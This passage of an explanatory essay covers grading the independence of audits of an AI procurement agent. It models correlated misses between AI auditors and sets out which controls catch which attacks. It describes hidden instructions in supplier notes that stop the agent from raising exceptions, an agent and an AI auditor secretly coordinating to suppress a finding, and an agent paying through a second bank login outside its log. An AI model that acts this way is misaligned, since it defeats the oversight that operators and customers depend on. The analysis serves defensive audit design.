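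The proposal for comprehension audits takes the second view. Auditors may use AI to explore the material, but they must understand it well enough to justify their opinions themselves. A reviewer can then question the auditor, and an appeals board can overrule them. The auditor's opinion may still be wrong, and these checks help little if nobody has kept the evidence that would show the mistake.

The second view seems right that some judgment remains, because somebody has to write the rules and decide what they leave out. But even imperfect rules help, because an auditor who has to define "serious" in advance doesn't yet know whether the definition will embarrass a client.

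Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that if work must pass both a fixed check and a judge, the judge can reject more work but can't let through anything the check would have stopped. An audit contract could apply this by requiring the report to include every mismatch the matching program finds. The auditor could add findings of her own and explain, under her name, why she thinks a mismatch is minor, but she couldn't remove one.

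## A worked example: one audit, the attacks on it and what catches each

Suppose the operator hires an outside firm to audit the procurement agent's March payments, and a customer who trusts neither of them wants to know how much to rely on the firm's report. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander published a protocol for grading such audits. It scores an audit's independence on three axes, each from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing.

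| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and agent share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator, which reviews its own agent | Model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | Some components, such as the tools | Ordinary logs that the operator can rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | Neither the model's vendor nor the tools | Signed tool calls in a Merkle log with outside witnesses |
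| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | As for grade 2, with several vendors' models and a fixed program for the most important checks | Records from attested hardware, or with cryptographic proof of the model's output |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report only has to defeat the weakest part of the audit. If a regulator appoints an auditor that runs the operator's own model and relies on the agent's own account, the audit gets a 0.

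Existing rules mostly deal with control. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that its definition of an independent auditor doesn't cover shared models or the quality of the evidence. The British government's 2026 toolkit for public-sector AI calls for logs, but not for logs that reveal tampering.

### The March audit in seven steps

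In this audit, the agent ran in an enclave during March, signed each tool call and committed it to a log with outside witnesses. The firm repeats the three-way match with a fixed program and uses models from other vendors, also in enclaves, to read the suppliers' notes.

| Step | What the auditor does | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Lists the agent's identities, tools, permissions and the systems it can change, and does the same for any AI auditor | Whether the list matches the operator's login system and gateway settings |
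| 2. Control | Maps who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party | Contracts, payment records and declarations of interest |
| 3. Shared components | Compares the agent's and auditor's models, tools, safeguards and hosting | The model identifiers in the attestations |
| 4. Evidence | Traces and grades every record on which the opinion rests | A sample of the records, by grading them again |
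| 5. Testing | Tries hidden instructions and other attacks on the agent | A sample of the tests, by repeating them |
| 6. Opinion | Has a named person sign, with authority to refuse | That person's authority, and that no AI system issued the opinion |
| 7. Report | Publishes the opinion with all three grades | Whether each conclusion leads back to a record |

An ordinary customer couldn't make all of these checks, because few operators would give every customer access to their login systems. A regulator or an insurer could insist on that access.

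If either side withholds details of its model in the third step, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect vendors to object to this cap, but without it an auditor could improve its grade by keeping its model secret.

To grade the record of the chair payment in the fourth step, the firm checks that the attestation matches the published hash of the agent's software and that the signing key belongs to that software. It then checks the signature, the inclusion proof and the consistency proofs. A record that passes every check gets a 3. Without the attestation it gets a 2, and an unsigned log entry gets a 1. If the opinion depends on even one unsigned entry, the evidence for the whole audit gets a 1.

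This audit scores 2 for control, 3 for shared components and 3 for evidence, so its overall grade is 2. It would reach 3 only if somebody other than the operator appointed and paid the firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on every axis for high-risk systems. For safety-critical systems they suggest 3 for control, 2 for shared components and 3 for evidence.

The company Certisyn has applied the protocol to its own verification service and given itself a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat these scores only as an illustration, because a company that grades itself would get a 0 for control.

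### Four faults, three set-ups

Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the outside firm with two cheaper set-ups. Self-attestation, in which the agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions, scores 0 on every axis. In the internal audit, the operator's audit team runs a second agent over ordinary logs. This audit scores 1 for control and 1 for evidence, but 0 for shared components because the second agent uses the same model family and tools as the first.

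The example covers four faults. A supplier's note can contain a hidden instruction that stops the agent from raising an exception, as with the chairs. A supplier can send the same invoice twice with different payee details. Someone at the operator can rewrite the log afterwards. The agent and an AI auditor can collude to suppress a finding. The table gives the model's probability that the audit both finds and reports a fault that the agent missed.

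| Fault | Self-attestation | Internal audit, same model family | Outside firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Rewritten log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Secret coordination | No second agent | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages follow from numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. They say nobody should quote the percentages as detection rates for an actual system.

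The zeros for the internal audit don't depend on the chosen numbers. An operator can rewrite ordinary logs without leaving a trace, so even a perfect auditor would have nothing to find. In the model, an auditor also needs tamper-evident records to detect secret coordination. For the outside firm, a fixed program always detects the duplicate invoice, and the log's proofs always expose the rewriting. The missing 10% is an allowance for a firm that finds the fault and doesn't report it.

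Comparing other combinations can help anyone deciding what to pay for. An outside firm that uses the agent's model family and a witnessed log reports only 8.9% of hidden instructions. An internal team with different models and attested records reports 51.6%. An auditor appointed by a regulator but given only ordinary logs reports 85.9% of hidden instructions but none of the rewritten logs.

### Why auditors that share a model miss the same faults

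The explanation comes from engineers who study backup systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program. Different people had written the versions independently, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

Suppose the agent and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1% (0.10 × 0.10). The common-shock model adds a probability g that something they share makes both miss a fault for the same reason, such as a note that fools every model in the family. Otherwise, each misses the fault independently with probability q. This gives two equations:

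- The miss rate for either one is g + (1 − g)q.
- The chance that both miss is g + (1 − g)q².

For the internal audit, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that shared components cause 90% of the auditor's misses, so g is 0.09. The 5.9% then follows in four steps:

1. To give a miss rate of 0.10, q must be (0.10 − 0.09) / 0.91, or about 0.011.
2. The chance that both miss is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or 0.0901.
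3. The agent misses 10% of all faults and both miss 9.01%, so the auditor catches about 9.9% of the faults that the agent missed.
4. The model assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%.

For the outside firm, we assume that shared components cause only 5% of the auditor's misses. The same steps give a catch rate of 85.9%. The firm reports 90% of what it finds, so the share both caught and reported is 77.3%.

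The 5% is hard to defend because it rests on the assumption that using several vendors' models removes nearly all shared misses, even for faults that the fixed program doesn't check. When Ghanem and Al-Bander drop this assumption, the outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The internal audit's 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary its two inputs. The gap between the two set-ups remains in every version they tried.

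For the chairs, even 77.3% looks too low. The matching program compares 120 with 100 and never reads the supplier's note, so it would find the mismatch every time if the invoice and receipt were genuine. The model's figure fits exceptions that need judgement, such as whether the "office seating" on an invoice is what the company ordered.

#### The floor

Adding auditors that share the agent's model doesn't help much. If n is the number of AI systems that look at a fault, including the agent, the chance that all of them miss it is g + (1 − g)qⁿ. Extra auditors reduce qⁿ but not g, so with g at 0.09 the chance never falls below 9%. In this probability model, one auditor from a different vendor lowers it to 4.9%.

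Real auditors may not have such a floor. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that correlations between pairs of auditors can't establish one. Some faults may just be harder to find than others, with none that every auditor is certain to miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that both explanations can give the same 4.9% chance that two reviewers both miss a fault. With nine reviewers, the chance that all of them miss it is 4.6% if there is a floor and 0.9% if faults only differ in difficulty. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing groups of at least three auditors on faults already known to be present.

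### Nine judges, two votes

The model's figure for auditors from different vendors comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study of AI judges. Kohli gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

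The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for correlated auditors, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

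Choosing models from different companies helped surprisingly little. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. These were classification tasks, often involving sentences that people disagree about, so auditors checking invoices may do better or worse.

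Ghanem and Al-Bander round the result to two votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44. With a miss rate of 10%, shared causes would account for up to 46% of an auditor's misses. Under a safety standard for electronic systems, the expected share is 0.5% to 5% when the backup uses a different design.

Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to each of 400 prompts. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent votes.

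The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's worth rose from 1.9 votes to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%). This matters less in an audit, because the auditors don't have to vote. If a small model flags the chair payment, a person can look at the invoice.

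A fixed program seems to be a better partner for an AI auditor than another AI. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested filters that decide whether to let an agent act, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of those models was paired with a set of fixed rules, 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the expected 1.4%. Yang couldn't establish that the model's errors were fully independent of the rules' errors, and fixed rules also miss many problems that nobody wrote them to catch.

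#### Different models, same records

Auditors can depend on the same evidence as well as the same model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts how many faults in the underlying sources it would take to mislead enough reviewers for an approval. Suppose five AI auditors examine March and three must approve the result. If three of them rely on the harness's log, one false log is enough to mislead all three, even if all five models come from different companies.

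He and Yu prove that adding auditors can't raise this count if the number of approvals stays at three. The audit needs separate sources, such as the bank's statement and the delivery company's records. They use a mathematical model and simulations, and assume that someone has correctly listed where each auditor's information came from. That list could be wrong if two apparently separate sources copy the same database.

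### A removed finding and a split view

Ghanem and Al-Bander's four faults don't cover an auditor who finds the chair payment but leaves it out of the report. Their model accounts for this only through its reporting rates, which are 60% for an internal team, 90% for a firm that the operator pays and 100% for an auditor that a third party appoints and pays.

The 90% looks optimistic. In Gujarat, the factories' own auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when back-checks found 59%. At that rate, about one violation in eight reaches the regulator. If the outside firm behaved the same way, its figure for hidden instructions would fall from 77.3% to about 10%. Auditing a purchasing agent is different from measuring chimney emissions, and some of the Gujarat auditors may have measured badly instead of hiding what they found. But the comparison suggests who pays the auditor could matter much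 more than the model implies.

A findings register would expose the omission if the matching program had already registered the chair payment.

A strict enough quorum of witnesses would prevent the log's operator from showing the customer a version of the register without that entry. The protocol calls for outside witnesses but doesn't specify how many. A log with one witness can therefore get the same evidence grade as a log with five, so the customer should ask for the number of signatures as well as the grade.

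The evidence grade also covers the records the opinion is based on, not the auditor's list of findings, so the March audit would have an overall grade of 2 with or without a register.

### How well the weakest-link rule works

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their rule, which takes the lowest of three grades as the overall grade, by running the model on all 64 combinations of grades. They compared the overall grade with the worst result across the four faults, on the same scale, because an attacker can choose which fault to exploit. Taking the lowest grade overstated the protection in 26.6% of combinations, while averaging the grades overstated it in 92.2%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 15.6% and predicted the worst result slightly better than the lowest grade did, but understated the protection more often. They kept the lowest grade partly because it is easier to read.

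Audits with the same overall grade can perform very differently, though. Among those with a grade of 1, the internal team with different models and attested records had the highest worst result, 51.6%. The regulator's auditor with ordinary logs had the lowest, 0%, because it can't detect a rewritten log. A customer should therefore look at all three grades, which the protocol requires auditors to publish.

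The suggested minimums are also unreliable. High-risk audits must score at least 2 on every axis, so that internal team fails because it scores 1 for control. But its worst result is 51.6%, which is higher than the 45.8% for an audit that scores exactly 2 on every axis. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the minimums placeholders until someone measures how auditors perform on real faults.

All four faults can be detected without attested evidence. But if the operator can invent records before they reach the log, the worst result falls to zero for every audit with an evidence grade below 3. Even the reliability of grade 3 evidence depends on who guards the machine, since an operator with physical access may be able to forge an attestation.

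The model also doesn't account for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged all 2,000 payments would appear to detect everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander want to add a penalty for false alarms.

#### A good record of part of March

The most serious problem for the March audit is that the log may cover only some of what the agent did, even if its records are excellent. Suppose the agent has a second login to the bank that doesn't pass through the enclave. Every record in the log could still earn a 3, but payments made with the second login would be missing from it. A declaration of scope helps only if the auditor knows about the second login, so the firm also needs the kind of independent record that Zhao requires.

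The bank's statement is the firm's best check on the operator, but the grading rule, taken literally, discourages using it. Banks don't usually sign their statements and enter them in a witnessed log, so the statement would get an evidence grade of 1 at most. The lowest-graded record sets the grade for all the evidence, so adding the statement would lower the audit's overall grade from 2 to 1.

The bank could fix this by signing the statement, and the firm would then enter the statement's hash in the witnessed log. The evidence grade would then be 2, and so would the overall grade. If the bank won't cooperate, the customer should prefer the audit that includes the statement, even though its grade is lower.

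### What catches each attack

The costs below leave out the auditor's fee, which would probably be far higher than most of them for a company of this size.

| Attack | What exposes it | What the customer must still trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction suppresses an exception | A fixed program that repeats the three-way match | The orders, invoices and receipts | Very little computing |
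| A supplier sends an invoice twice with a new payee | A rule that looks for repeated invoices and changed bank details | The list of approved payees | Very little computing |
| A payment is missing from the agent's log | The bank's statement | The bank, and that there is no other account | A monthly reconciliation |
| The operator rewrites the log | Proofs against a witnessed checkpoint | The witnesses | 48 microseconds per event in *Agent Flight Recorder*, plus publication |
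| The operator invents records before logging them | Attested hardware, and records from outsiders | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | About double the cost of running the model in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues |
| The AI auditor has the agent's blind spots, or coordinates with it | Other vendors' models and a fixed program | The vendors' statements about their models | Fees for the extra models |
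| The auditor removes a finding | A findings register | That the auditor registered the finding | One log entry per finding |
| The auditor never registers a finding | A second team that repeats some audits | The second team | A fifth more audit work, if it repeats one audit in five |
| The log shows people different histories | Signatures from four of five witnesses | That at most two witnesses are corrupt | Little, if a witnessed public log already exists |
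| The auditor softens the report before signing | A log of every draft | That the first draft was honest | One log entry per draft |
| The operator edits the signed report | The auditor's signature | That nobody has stolen the auditor's key | Almost nothing |
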